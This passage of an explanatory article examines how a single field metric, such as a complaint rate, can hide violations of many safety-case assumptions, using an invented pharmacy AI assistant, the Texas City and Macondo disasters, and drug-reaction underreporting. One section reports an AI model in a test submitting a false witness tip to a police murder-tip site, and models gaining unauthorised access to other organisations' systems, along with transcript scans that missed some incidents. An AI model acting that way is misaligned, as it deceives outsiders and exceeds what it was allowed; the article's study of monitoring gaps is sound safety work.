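# Common-cause blindness: when one field metric backs many safety assumptions

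## Safety cases, field metrics and how one metric comes to back many assumptions

Common-cause blindness is a weakness in how organisations monitor a system after release. An organisation's argument that its system is safe rests on assumptions about the system, its users and its surroundings. Often a single number, such as a complaint rate or an incident count, is the only way to detect that several of those assumptions no longer hold. If that number stops responding, or if someone finds a way to keep it low, those assumptions can all fail without an alarm. The idea combines two older ones, common-cause failure from reliability engineering and the safety performance indicator, which aviation used before the developers of self-driving vehicles did.

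### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the argument must be convincing, understandable and sound, and must concern one particular use of the system in one particular setting. A case for a drug-information assistant that nurses use on a ward therefore does not cover the same assistant on a public website.

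The argument in a safety case is usually structured as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below that together support it, and test results, analyses and records at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety adopted them later, and since 2024 they have drawn much interest as a tool for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

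Evidence alone almost never establishes a claim. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a test. The conclusion that it will protect customers also depends on the assumption that customers phrase their requests roughly as the testers did. An assumption is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings that the safety case relies on and that can become false after release. An assumption that has become false in the field is a violation.

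Assumptions become false for ordinary reasons. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, mention data that drift away from what the system learned on, and changing requirements or new technology that invalidate the designers' beliefs about the surroundings. AI products add other reasons. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification, with applications that run on another company's language model. The supplier can change the model without notice, and the application's owner may be unable to check how the risks have changed. Owners also retrain models, refresh data and connect new tools.

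A developer can weaken its own safety assumptions by improving its product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers point out that the company was building many of the underlying abilities that could undermine this argument, since those abilities also make a better product. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

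Safety engineers have long described the safety case as a document to be kept up to date throughout the system's life, but practice falls short of that. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) observe that engineers of conventional systems treat safety cases as nearly static, and Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI literature for concentrating on the moment of deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

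An invented example makes the problem concrete. An online pharmacy runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and orders. Its safety case claims that the assistant does not cause serious harm to customers, and relies on five assumptions:

- Users are adults.
- A filter blocks dangerous dosing advice.
- Answers match the current product leaflets.
- Users check prescription questions with a pharmacist.
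- No customer sees another customer's data.

Any of these assumptions could hold at release and fail a year later. Teenagers might discover the site. The supplier might replace the underlying model, and the filter, which engineers tuned to the old model's phrasing, might start to miss answers it should block. A manufacturer might revise a leaflet without anyone updating the assistant's copy. The assumption about pharmacists could fail because the product improves, since customers have less reason to ask anyone else when the answers sound better. A change to how the site stores sessions could show one customer's order history to another.

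The pharmacy monitors all five with one metric, complaints per 10,000 conversations, and an alarm goes off when the rate rises above 5. In a month with 200,000 conversations and 60 complaints, the rate is 3, so the alarm does not go off.

### Indicators and what their silence means

The complaint rate is a field metric, a number computed from a system in real use. With its threshold and its link to the safety case, it becomes a safety performance indicator, or indicator for short. This term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard's approach as claim-based, in that it prescribes the topics a safety case must address. UL 4600 defines an indicator as a metric that is supported by evidence and compared with a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case".

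*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) sets out this definition and explains its parts. "Evidence" means that the values are measured, not calculated from theory. The threshold is needed because a number alone has no meaning for safety. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. "Condition a claim" means that the result of the comparison, true or false, bears on one particular claim in the argument. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is only a performance figure. For instance, smooth cornering pleases passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

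The metric is there to catch mistakes in the safety argument. The designers may have overlooked a way a claim could fail, or made an assumption that holds less well on the road than they expected. When the metric crosses its threshold, the claim has failed and somebody has to repair the safety case.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the claim is true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) states that an alarm falsifies the claim, but that the claim can be false while the indicator raises no alarm. For example, a customer who follows wrong dosing advice and never connects it with feeling ill the next day does not complain, so the rate stays at 3 even though the assumption about the filter is false.

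Even an alarm does not prove that an assumption is false. If a manufacturer's safety case budgets for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not show that the case is wrong, because it may be the one in the budget. Only the record of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many incidents. Similarly, a late delivery that annoys hundreds of customers could push the pharmacy's rate above 5 even if all five assumptions hold.

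Sources differ on how much a period without an alarm, here called a silence, supports a safety claim. Under the 2021 definition, an uncrossed threshold counts as support. Ratiu and colleagues are more guarded, because an indicator need not catch every way in which its claim can fail. Herd and Heinemann take a middle position, in which the absence of alarms is weak evidence that accumulates, while an alarm should lower confidence at once.

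The disagreement mostly dissolves once the indicator's sensitivity enters the picture. Sensitivity is the probability that an indicator raises an alarm when the assumption it watches is violated. Let *p* be the probability of a violation before anyone looks at the indicator, let *s* be the sensitivity, and ignore false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after a silence is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

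If *p* is 10% and the indicator has a sensitivity of 0.9, silence lowers the probability of a violation to about 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the probability falls only to about 9%, and with a sensitivity of zero it stays at 10% however long the silence lasts. Silence therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the indicator would have responded to a violation, which can't be determined from the silence itself.

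Herd and Heinemann's demonstration shows how easily a calculation can leave this out. They monitor a vision system that detects traffic cones in a simulator, and score it in windows of ten video frames. A frame counts as a failure if the system misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and otherwise as a success. Belief in the indicator is the number of successes divided by two more than the number of frames, so ten clean frames give 10/12, or about 0.83. That belief then feeds into confidence in the claim. But a frame with no cones also counts as a success, so a stretch of empty road would raise confidence in cone detection. The simulator also records where every cone is, whereas the pharmacy has no record of which answers were wrong.

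Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions or injuries. Leading indicators measure conditions that come before harm, such as pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect or safety functions that trigger unexpectedly. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard does not govern chat assistants, but the pharmacy would not meet this rule because it measures only complaints, which arrive after something has gone wrong for a customer.

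Researchers have extended these indicators from vehicles to frontier AI. According to Lee and colleagues, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) ties claims to live metrics so that developers can refresh the evidence as a model's behaviour and uses change. Lee and colleagues build on this idea in their 2026 work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests, as further work, using indicators after deployment to update the probabilities in a safety case. These are proposals and methods, and they don't show that AI developers already run their safety cases this way.

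### Common-cause failure and defence in depth

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards through one cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary gives design deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural events and saturated signals as examples of such causes. *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives a household example. Someone with an early appointment sets several clock radios, some to buzz and others to play different stations. If one radio breaks or one station goes off the air, the other alarms still work. But all the radios run off the wall sockets, so a power cut stops every one of them.

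The pharmacy is worse off than the owner of the clock radios. Its complaint rate is a shared metric, meaning a field metric that alone monitors two or more assumptions. The five entries in the safety case that cite an indicator all cite the complaint rate, so any fault that stops it from responding at all leaves all five assumptions unmonitored. This can happen without anyone noticing. According to the IAEA's glossary, a component has failed once it can no longer do its job, even if it isn't needed at the time, and a backup's failure may stay hidden until the backup is needed.

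Defence in depth is the use of several successive safeguards, so that no single failure leads to harm. *Defense in depth*, a definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a design in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Having several safeguards is not enough. They also need to be independent, meaning that the failure of one safeguard or indicator does not change the probability that another fails. Diversity means building them on different principles, data or people, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. The NRC (2016) lists independence separately from redundancy, which means having more than one component for the same job, such as a second pump. Two dashboards that use the same complaint log are redundant but not independent.

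The pharmacy's safety case includes two safeguards. If the filter lets a dangerous dose through, the customer's conversation with a pharmacist should still catch it. But the pharmacy uses the same complaint rate to monitor both safeguards, so it can go on believing that both work after the filter has degraded and customers have stopped asking pharmacists.

### Why one metric ends up with many assumptions

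Shared metrics like the pharmacy's mostly arise by default rather than by design, in large part because safety cases contain so many assumptions. A modest case with fifty low-level claims, each resting on four assumptions, contains two hundred. Monitoring each one separately would require two hundred metrics, each with its own threshold, and people to respond to the alarms. Ratiu and colleagues assume that only some of the claims in a large safety case can feasibly have indicators. An author could honestly mark the other assumptions as unmonitored, but it is more comfortable to enter a metric the organisation already has.

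That number is usually a count of outcomes. The pharmacy's support desk logs complaints whether or not anyone writes a safety case, so the complaint rate takes almost no extra work to obtain. Somebody would have to survey customers or search the pharmacists' records to learn whether customers ask a pharmacist, and compare a sample of answers with the leaflets to learn whether they match. The Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA) criticizes the same reliance on easily collected numbers in construction, where firms use the rate of recordable injuries, and urges them to measure what drives change, "not just what's easy to count". A low count of ordinary injuries can coexist with a very large hazard, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion of 2005.

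The third and least visible reason is that a broad metric fits almost any claim, because it is easy to imagine a plausible way for the claim's failure to end in a complaint. A parent would complain if a child got adult dosing advice, a customer would complain about seeing a stranger's prescriptions, and someone who noticed that an answer contradicted the leaflet in the box might complain too. Each story is plausible by itself, and each lets the author fill in the indicator field for one more assumption. The one-sentence definition in UL 4600 does not prevent this, since it requires a metric, a threshold and a claim but does not quantify how likely the metric is to respond when the claim fails. The standard does have a clause on checking and improving the predictive power of indicators. Herd and Heinemann expressly allow one indicator to serve several claims.

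RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, uses stricter guidance, a list of thirty criteria for safety indicators in companies with major accident hazards. It gives a causal link with the risk as an example. For the pharmacy, meeting that criterion would require asking what fraction of leaflet errors customers ever notice, which the believable stories leave out. Laxman and colleagues say that it generally takes a combination of indicators to reflect safety performance, and they know of no widely used standard method for specifying them. Without one, whoever is writing the safety case tends to choose the indicators, using whatever data are at hand.

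A threshold shared by five different claims should be a warning sign. If a threshold states how good a metric has to be for one claim in its context, different claims should rarely need the same one. A pharmacy might tolerate a few outdated sentences about storage temperature in 10,000 conversations, but it should not tolerate five customers reading other people's prescriptions. An alarm threshold of 5 complaints cannot suit both cases, and most likely it suits neither, because someone in customer service chose it as a sign of unhappy customers.

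*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other physical machines, recommends a practice that would expose such sharing. For every condition an operator monitors, the operator should write down the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the event. The pharmacy's table would list five different assumptions, all with the same signal and threshold. The response column would be hard to fill in, because the pharmacy could not tell from a rise to 6 complaints per 10,000 alone whether to repair the filter, refresh the leaflets or shut the site down over a data leak.

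The complaint rate's breadth is still useful, because customers may complain about a problem that nobody thought to list as an assumption, and a narrow indicator would miss it. Ratiu and colleagues use system-level events in a similar way. Some of their meta-indicators (indicators about other indicators) flag losses that occur without a warning from any lower-level indicator. The pharmacy can't use its complaint rate this way because it has no lower-level indicators to compare it with.

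Common-cause blindness occurs when one fault in a shared metric, or gaming of it, hides violations of several assumptions at once. Sharing a metric does not by itself cause this. As long as complaints rise when any of the five assumptions fails, the pharmacy has limited but working monitoring. With or without common-cause blindness, the pharmacy sees 3 complaints per 10,000 conversations and gets no alarm.

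## Metrics that do not respond to the harm that matters: Texas City and Macondo

A metric can miss a violation that does not change anything it counts, even if every report is filed and every number is accurate. The best-documented cases come from the oil industry, where companies took a low rate of worker injuries as a sign that their plants and wells were under control.

### The injury rate at Texas City

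On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while starting up a unit that processes petrol components. Pressure relief devices opened and sent hot flammable liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges, whose stack was open to the air. The drum and stack could not hold all the liquid, and some escaped and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. This account comes from the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the US agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

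The year before, BP's chief executive had praised the refinery for its "best year ever" in safety because its rate of recordable injuries was low, as the CSB explains in the third volume of its Macondo investigation (2016). An injury is recordable if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off work, restricted duties or a transfer, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The rate is the number of such cases per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year.

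Most recordable injuries come from slips, falls, vehicle accidents and dropped objects. Safety engineers call the prevention of such injuries personal safety. They use the term process safety for the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, which depends on other things:

- Engineers have identified the ways in which dangerous material could escape.
- Maintenance crews inspect and repair equipment on time.
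- Alarms and emergency shutdown devices work.
- Operators know the procedures and follow them.

In a safety case, these would be assumptions, and BP treated a falling injury rate as evidence for all of them. But an overdue inspection or an undersized drum does not raise the injury rate until liquid escapes and hurts someone. Gloves and safety glasses can lower the rate without preventing a tower from overfilling.

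After the accident, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, and had mistaken improvement in those rates for acceptable process safety performance. An internal BP audit from 2004 did record a 12% fall in the frequency of recordable incidents between 2002 and 2003 across the company's refining and marketing business. The panel judged BP's management of personal safety relatively effective, but found material deficiencies in process safety at the same refineries.

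The panel's finding is about how BP's managers interpreted their metrics. The panel had good evidence for this finding, including interviews with more than 700 people and technical reviews at the refineries. It did not investigate the explosion, because duplicating the CSB's work on causes was outside its charter.

BP had some signs of danger that the injury rate could not reflect. The refinery had two fatal accidents in 2004, the year of the praise. That year, according to the CSB, audits, equipment reviews and incident investigations documented major deficiencies that the refinery failed to correct. An environmental assessment of the site had ranked discharges from the blowdown drums as its second-highest risk. Yet the Review Panel, citing BP's own investigation, reports that when the refinery assessed its major accident risks in 2003, the top 80 included nothing from the blowdown drums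 or from the unit that later exploded.

### Transocean's two safety metrics

Five years later BP was drilling the Macondo well, which it had designed, in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling contractor Transocean supplied the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and most of the workforce. On 20 April 2010 the crew lost control of the well, and an explosion and fire killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate.

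Transocean told its shareholders the following spring that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for the basis of that statement. Transocean (2011) agreed to amend its annual report, and its *Form 10-K/A* (2011) explains the two metrics behind the claim.

One was the recordable injury rate. The other, the total potential severity rate, scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and divided the total by hours worked, as the injury rate did. Transocean changed its scoring method in 2009, so the table uses the company's recalculated severity figure for 2008 to make all three years comparable.

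| Year | Recordable injury rate | Potential severity rate | Transocean deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

Both metrics improved every year while the number of deaths rose, because even the worst accident in Transocean's history had little effect on either one. Its fleet worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable cases. The nine deaths count as nine cases, as nine cuts that needed stitches would, and without them the rate would have been about 0.70. If the company scored the blowout as one fatal incident worth 30 points, the blowout added about 0.15 to a severity rate of 35.4. Scoring every death separately would have added 1.3.

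Transocean also paid bonuses on these numbers. In 2010 safety accounted for 25% of the target bonus for senior executives, split equally between the two metrics. The injury rate just missed its target of 0.73, which earned 95.2% of that half, and the severity rate beat its target of 38, which earned 134.8%. Under the formula, executives would have received 115% of the target safety bonus for the year of the blowout. The board's compensation committee cut the payment for the injury rate to zero, which left 67.4%. After a public outcry, the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead.

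The committee had also overridden the formula in 2008 and 2009 because of deaths in those years, and in 2009 it cancelled the executives' entire bonus. It still used both metrics in 2010, and for the third year in a row it concluded that the result was wrong. Tying pay to a metric also gives people a reason to improve the number without improving safety, but that is a separate mechanism.

Neither metric measured control of the well. When oil, gas or water enters a well unexpectedly, drillers call it a kick. A kick means that the first barrier, usually the weight of the drilling fluid, has failed, and the crew has to notice the flow and close the well. Transocean had compiled statistics on kicks for 2005 to 2009, including 71 in 2009, and suggested in its report using the volume of a kick as an indicator of how well a crew responds. But the company's safety targets covered injuries, dropped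 objects and spills, and its bonus formula did not mention major hazards.

BP's figures for the Gulf of Mexico were somewhat broader. According to the CSB, BP's 2009 report to managers covered leaks, fires and a process safety index as well as injuries, but it had no indicator for kicks or for the condition of the barriers meant to stop a blowout. It listed overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk as leading indicators but gave no numbers for them.

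### Process safety indicators after Texas City

The CSB concluded from Texas City that the whole industry lacked suitable indicators. In 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. The result was API Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). According to Keim, who testified about it to the CSB for API, the standards body approved it on 13 April 2010, a week before the Macondo blowout. The standard covers refineries and petrochemical plants, so it would not have applied to the rig. An international producers' association published a similar scheme for drilling and production in 2011.

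RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts releases of dangerous material with the most serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire, and Tier 2 counts lesser releases. Tier 3 counts occasions when conditions went outside set limits and a safety system had to act, such as when a relief device opened, whether or not anyone was hurt. Tier 4 measures whether the safeguards are in good order. Keim's examples include inspections of safety-critical equipment, training completed on schedule, emergency drills, and action items closed from earlier reviews. A company that follows the standard must develop its own Tier 4 indicators.

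If Texas City had used these tiers in 2004, an overdue inspection could have counted against the assumption about maintenance, and an opened relief device against the assumption about operating limits. The tiers tie each number to a particular assumption, but they do not guarantee that a company picks the right ones. The CSB noted that a British industry group found Tiers 1 and 2 well defined for drilling but thought Tiers 3 and 4 needed clarification, and that it had particular difficulty with Tier 4 because people and organisations are harder to test than equipment.

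The CSB closed its recommendation in October 2022 as "Acceptable Alternative Action". The standard did in substance what the board had asked for, but the board criticized the makeup of the committee that drafted it. Although API had invited a broad range of people, the committee included no regulators, community leaders, environmental groups, scientific specialists, or people from other industries with experience of using indicators. The CSB regretted their absence but did not name any indicator that the committee had left out.

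API revised the standard in 2016 and 2021 and announced a fourth edition on 6 August 2026 (API, 2026). The new edition raises the cost thresholds for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in line with inflation. With fixed dollar thresholds, more and more minor events would count as prices rose. The edition also clarifies definitions and refines how companies assess fires, explosions and releases that don't ignite. It keeps the four tiers, with Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use because they differ from site to site. People outside a company therefore mostly see counts of releases that have already happened. In the announcement, API reports wide adoption around the world but gives no figures on whether the companies that adopted the standard have had fewer major accidents.

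### Whether injury rates track major accidents

The need to count kicks is obvious after a blowout, and the CSB admits that it proposes its indicators with the benefit of hindsight. Its main evidence against injury rates also has a weakness, because it consists of accidents at sites with good injury records. A Phillips chemical plant had worked several million hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people in 1989. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award weeks before an explosion killed seven people in 2010. The award then depended entirely on injury records.

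But the CSB chose these sites because they had accidents. The list leaves out sites with low injury rates and no accident, and sites with high rates, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it. Suppose 100 refineries have low injury rates and 4 of them suffer a major accident, while 100 others have high rates and 8 of them do. The injury rate would then help predict major accidents, but an investigator could still list four disasters at sites with low injury rates. The CSB's cases show that a low rate doesn't rule out a catastrophe, but they don't show how much it reduces the odds, if at all.

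Over three years, Transocean's injury and death figures moved in opposite directions. But one company and 15 deaths, most of them in a single accident, are far too little data to establish a correlation. Major accidents are so rare that hardly any company could determine from its own records whether injuries and deaths are correlated.

A positive correlation between sites would not be enough to make the injury rate a good indicator. Well-run refineries may have fewer injuries and fewer explosions because the same competent managers look after both. For a safety case, the injury rate at a given refinery must rise when its equipment deteriorates. The strongest evidence on this comes from the Review Panel, which examined personal and process safety at the same five refineries. BP had focused on personal safety and improved it, while process safety remained poor, so the company could not rely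 on any link between the two.

Some warnings also came before Macondo. The Review Panel recommended in January 2007, more than three years earlier, that BP develop leading and lagging indicators for process safety, although its advice concerned refineries. In September 2009, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to his senior managers that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

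An indicator for kicks can be roughly checked against past records. In 2009, Transocean's crews detected 84% of kicks before 20 barrels had entered the well. An alarm set at 20 barrels would have gone off for the other 16%, or about 11 of that year's 71 kicks, which is one a month across the fleet. It would also have gone off on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, when the Macondo well took in 35 barrels and flowed for about 30 minutes before the crew noticed.

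This would not have predicted the blowout, since most large kicks end without one. But it would have been direct evidence against the assumption that this crew could spot a kick quickly, and somebody would have had to respond. Neither company investigated the event for its safety implications. The objection about hindsight is stronger at Texas City, where the refinery specifically assessed the risk of major accidents but left out the unit that exploded. Choosing the right items to monitor is harder than recommending that companies monitor the right kind of hazard.

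### The pharmacy's complaint rate, assumption by assumption

The pharmacy from the previous section can run the same check on its complaint rate before anything goes wrong. For each assumption, it has to ask what a customer would notice if the assumption failed, whether that customer would complain, and how many complaints would be enough to set off the alarm. At 200,000 conversations a month, the alarm goes off above 100 complaints. The pharmacy normally gets 60, so a violation has to add at least 41.

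**Users are adults.** A teenager who gets an answer has no reason to complain, and the parents probably don't know about the conversation. If teenagers add 20,000 conversations and no complaints, the complaint rate drops from 3 to about 2.7, which looks like an improvement on the dashboard.

**Users check prescription questions with a pharmacist.** Satisfied customers who skip the pharmacist have nothing to complain about. Skipping the pharmacist also removes some complaints, because a pharmacist is one of the few people who would tell a customer that the assistant's answer was wrong. If 10 of the present 60 complaints arise this way, the complaint rate falls to 2.5 when customers stop asking pharmacists, and the pharmacy also becomes less likely to hear about failures of the filter and the leaflets.

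**The filter blocks dangerous dosing advice.** Customers who ask about a dose probably can't recognise a dangerous one. Some will compare the answer with the label and complain. Others will notice no harm or won't link it to the answer. If the filter lets through 200 dangerous answers in a month and one customer in 20 complains, that adds 10 complaints. The complaint rate is much better at detecting a filter that blocks too many harmless questions, because people know when they have been refused an answer.

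**Answers match the current product leaflets.** How much complaints rise depends on what has changed. If the assistant gives the wrong pack size, many customers will notice when the parcel arrives, but if it omits a newly added warning about a drug interaction, the customer will see nothing wrong with the answer. If 2,000 answers are outdated and one customer in 100 complains, the pharmacy gets 20 more complaints.

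**No customer sees another customer's data.** Of all the violations, customers are most likely to report this one, because someone who opens the chat and finds a stranger's prescriptions knows immediately that something is wrong, although the stranger does not. But few customers may be affected. If 30 customers see someone else's order and all of them complain, the rate rises to 4.5 and the alarm stays off. A separate count of privacy complaints, with an alarm at the first one, would catch the leak.

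The table collects these guesses. The sizes are invented, and the pharmacy would have to replace them with estimates from its own records.

| Violation in one month | Change in complaints | Complaints per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 extra conversations with teenagers | 0 | 2.7 |
| Customers stop asking pharmacists | −10 | 2.5 |
| 200 dangerous answers pass the filter | +10 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 answers contradict the current leaflet | +20 | 4.0 |
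| 30 customers see another customer's order | +30 | 4.5 |

On these figures, no single violation sets off the alarm. If all five happened in the same month, the pharmacy would receive 110 complaints in 220,000 conversations, a rate of exactly 5 per 10,000, and the alarm would still not go off. One more complaint would set it off, so the result is sensitive to the guesses. Without the data leak, the other four violations together would give a rate of about 3.6.

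## How a signal is lost between a violated assumption and an alarm

Under the guesses above, the pharmacy's alarm stays off because each violation adds too few complaints. Those guesses used one number, such as one customer in 20, for the whole path from a bad answer to a complaint. On that path, someone must be affected, notice the problem, and report it. Staff must then classify and count the report, software must divide the count by usage and compare the result with a threshold, and somebody must read the alarm and act on it.

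Suppose the filter lets 200 dangerous answers through in a month with the usual 200,000 conversations. If a quarter of the customers who receive them notice the problem, and a fifth of those complain, the support desk gets 10 extra complaints. Staff mistake two of these for questions about delivery, so the count rises from 60 to 68 and the rate from 3.0 to 3.4 per 10,000 conversations. The fraction of dangerous answers that ends up in the count is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04. Because the fractions multiply, halving any of them halves the rise in the count, and if any of them is zero, the count doesn't rise at all.

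The early steps differ between assumptions, because a customer spots a stranger's order far more easily than a missing warning. But one change can affect those steps for several assumptions. If a new model words its answers more confidently, customers may doubt fewer of them, whether the mistake is in the dose or in an outdated leaflet. Once a customer reports a problem, the complaint takes the same route whichever assumption it concerns, so a break in that route weakens the monitoring of all five.

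### Harm to people who do not use the system

A complaint rate covers only people who are able to complain. If the assistant gives a woman the wrong dose for her father's tablets, he is the one who takes it, and he may never have heard of the assistant. If the pharmacy opened the service to care homes, staff would use the assistant but residents would suffer most of the harm. That one business decision would make complaints a weaker check on the filter, the leaflets and the advice to ask a pharmacist.

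In July 2026, an automated test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caused a problem for people who did not know an AI model was involved. In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia Police Department site that collects tips on unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was instructed not to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

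Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

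The impact was small partly because the spam label kept the false tip away from investigators, but they were also the outsiders most likely to notice it and complain. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip surfaced only because Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and ended with scenarios that the company considered lower-risk.

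This happened in a test, so nobody would expect a customer complaint rate to cover it. But the rate would have the same gap for a released product that sends messages or fills in forms on a customer's behalf, because the recipient is not a customer and may not know which company to complain to.

Anthropic found the tip by searching its own records, a method that doesn't depend on anyone complaining but can still miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for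 METR, an independent evaluator. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the first count had missed at least a quarter of the incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works, but the search would have missed any incident in a transcript that the first stage did not flag.

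### Noticing and reporting

The best measurements of how many reports go missing come from medicine. Many countries collect voluntary reports of adverse drug reactions. Researchers can estimate how many reactions go unreported by monitoring patients intensively, counting their reactions, and checking how many reached the reporting system.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 43 estimates of the share of reactions that go unreported, from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

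Reporting rates for individual severe reactions vary widely. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Over six years, 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In another Australian group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, the figure was 47.5%. Some hospitals do much better than the median, but 28% to 96% of the reactions in these three groups were lost to monitoring, even though a doctor could hardly overlook them.

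Underreporting would do limited damage if the share of reactions reported stayed constant. If 6% of reactions are always reported, 1,000 reactions yield 60 reports and 2,000 yield 120, so a threshold of 100 would separate the two cases. But if the number of reactions doubles while the share falls from 6% to 3%, the system receives 60 reports both times. Hazell and Shakir's middle range corresponds to reporting shares from 18% down to 2%, so 60 reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 reactions. Those estimates come from different settings, though, and they do not establish how much the share changes within one system from year to year.

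The share of harms that gets reported can probably change for all kinds of harm at once. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found a strong relationship between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor who thinks reporting is pointless will probably report fewer reactions of every kind. Likewise, if the pharmacy moves its complaint link from the chat window to a page three clicks away, complaints about doses, leaflets and privacy all fall, whether the aim was a tidier screen or fewer complaints.

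A signal can be lost before anyone decides whether to report it, so telling people to report more helps only if they have noticed something to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, of whom 38% admitted that they had not always reported reactions they were aware of. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognised one.

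The other 62% of respondents said they always reported. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of 94% unless most reactions go unrecognised or people overestimate how often they report, and this kind of survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. The pharmacy's customers have no medical training, so they would presumably recognise fewer problems than these professionals did.

### Classification and masking

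Once a report arrives, somebody has to classify it. The recordable injury rate that BP and Transocean relied on leaves out injuries treated with first aid, so a company that uses first aid more often gets a lower rate from the same accidents. At the pharmacy, the support desk's menu might offer "billing", "delivery", "account" and "other". If a customer writes that the assistant recommended twice the dose on the label, the complaint ends up under "other". If the customer phones a pharmacist instead, it may not enter the complaint log.

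Even perfect classification is no help if the pharmacy only looks at the total. Suppose that its complaints per 10,000 conversations change as follows between two months, with 200,000 conversations in each:

| Subject of complaint | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
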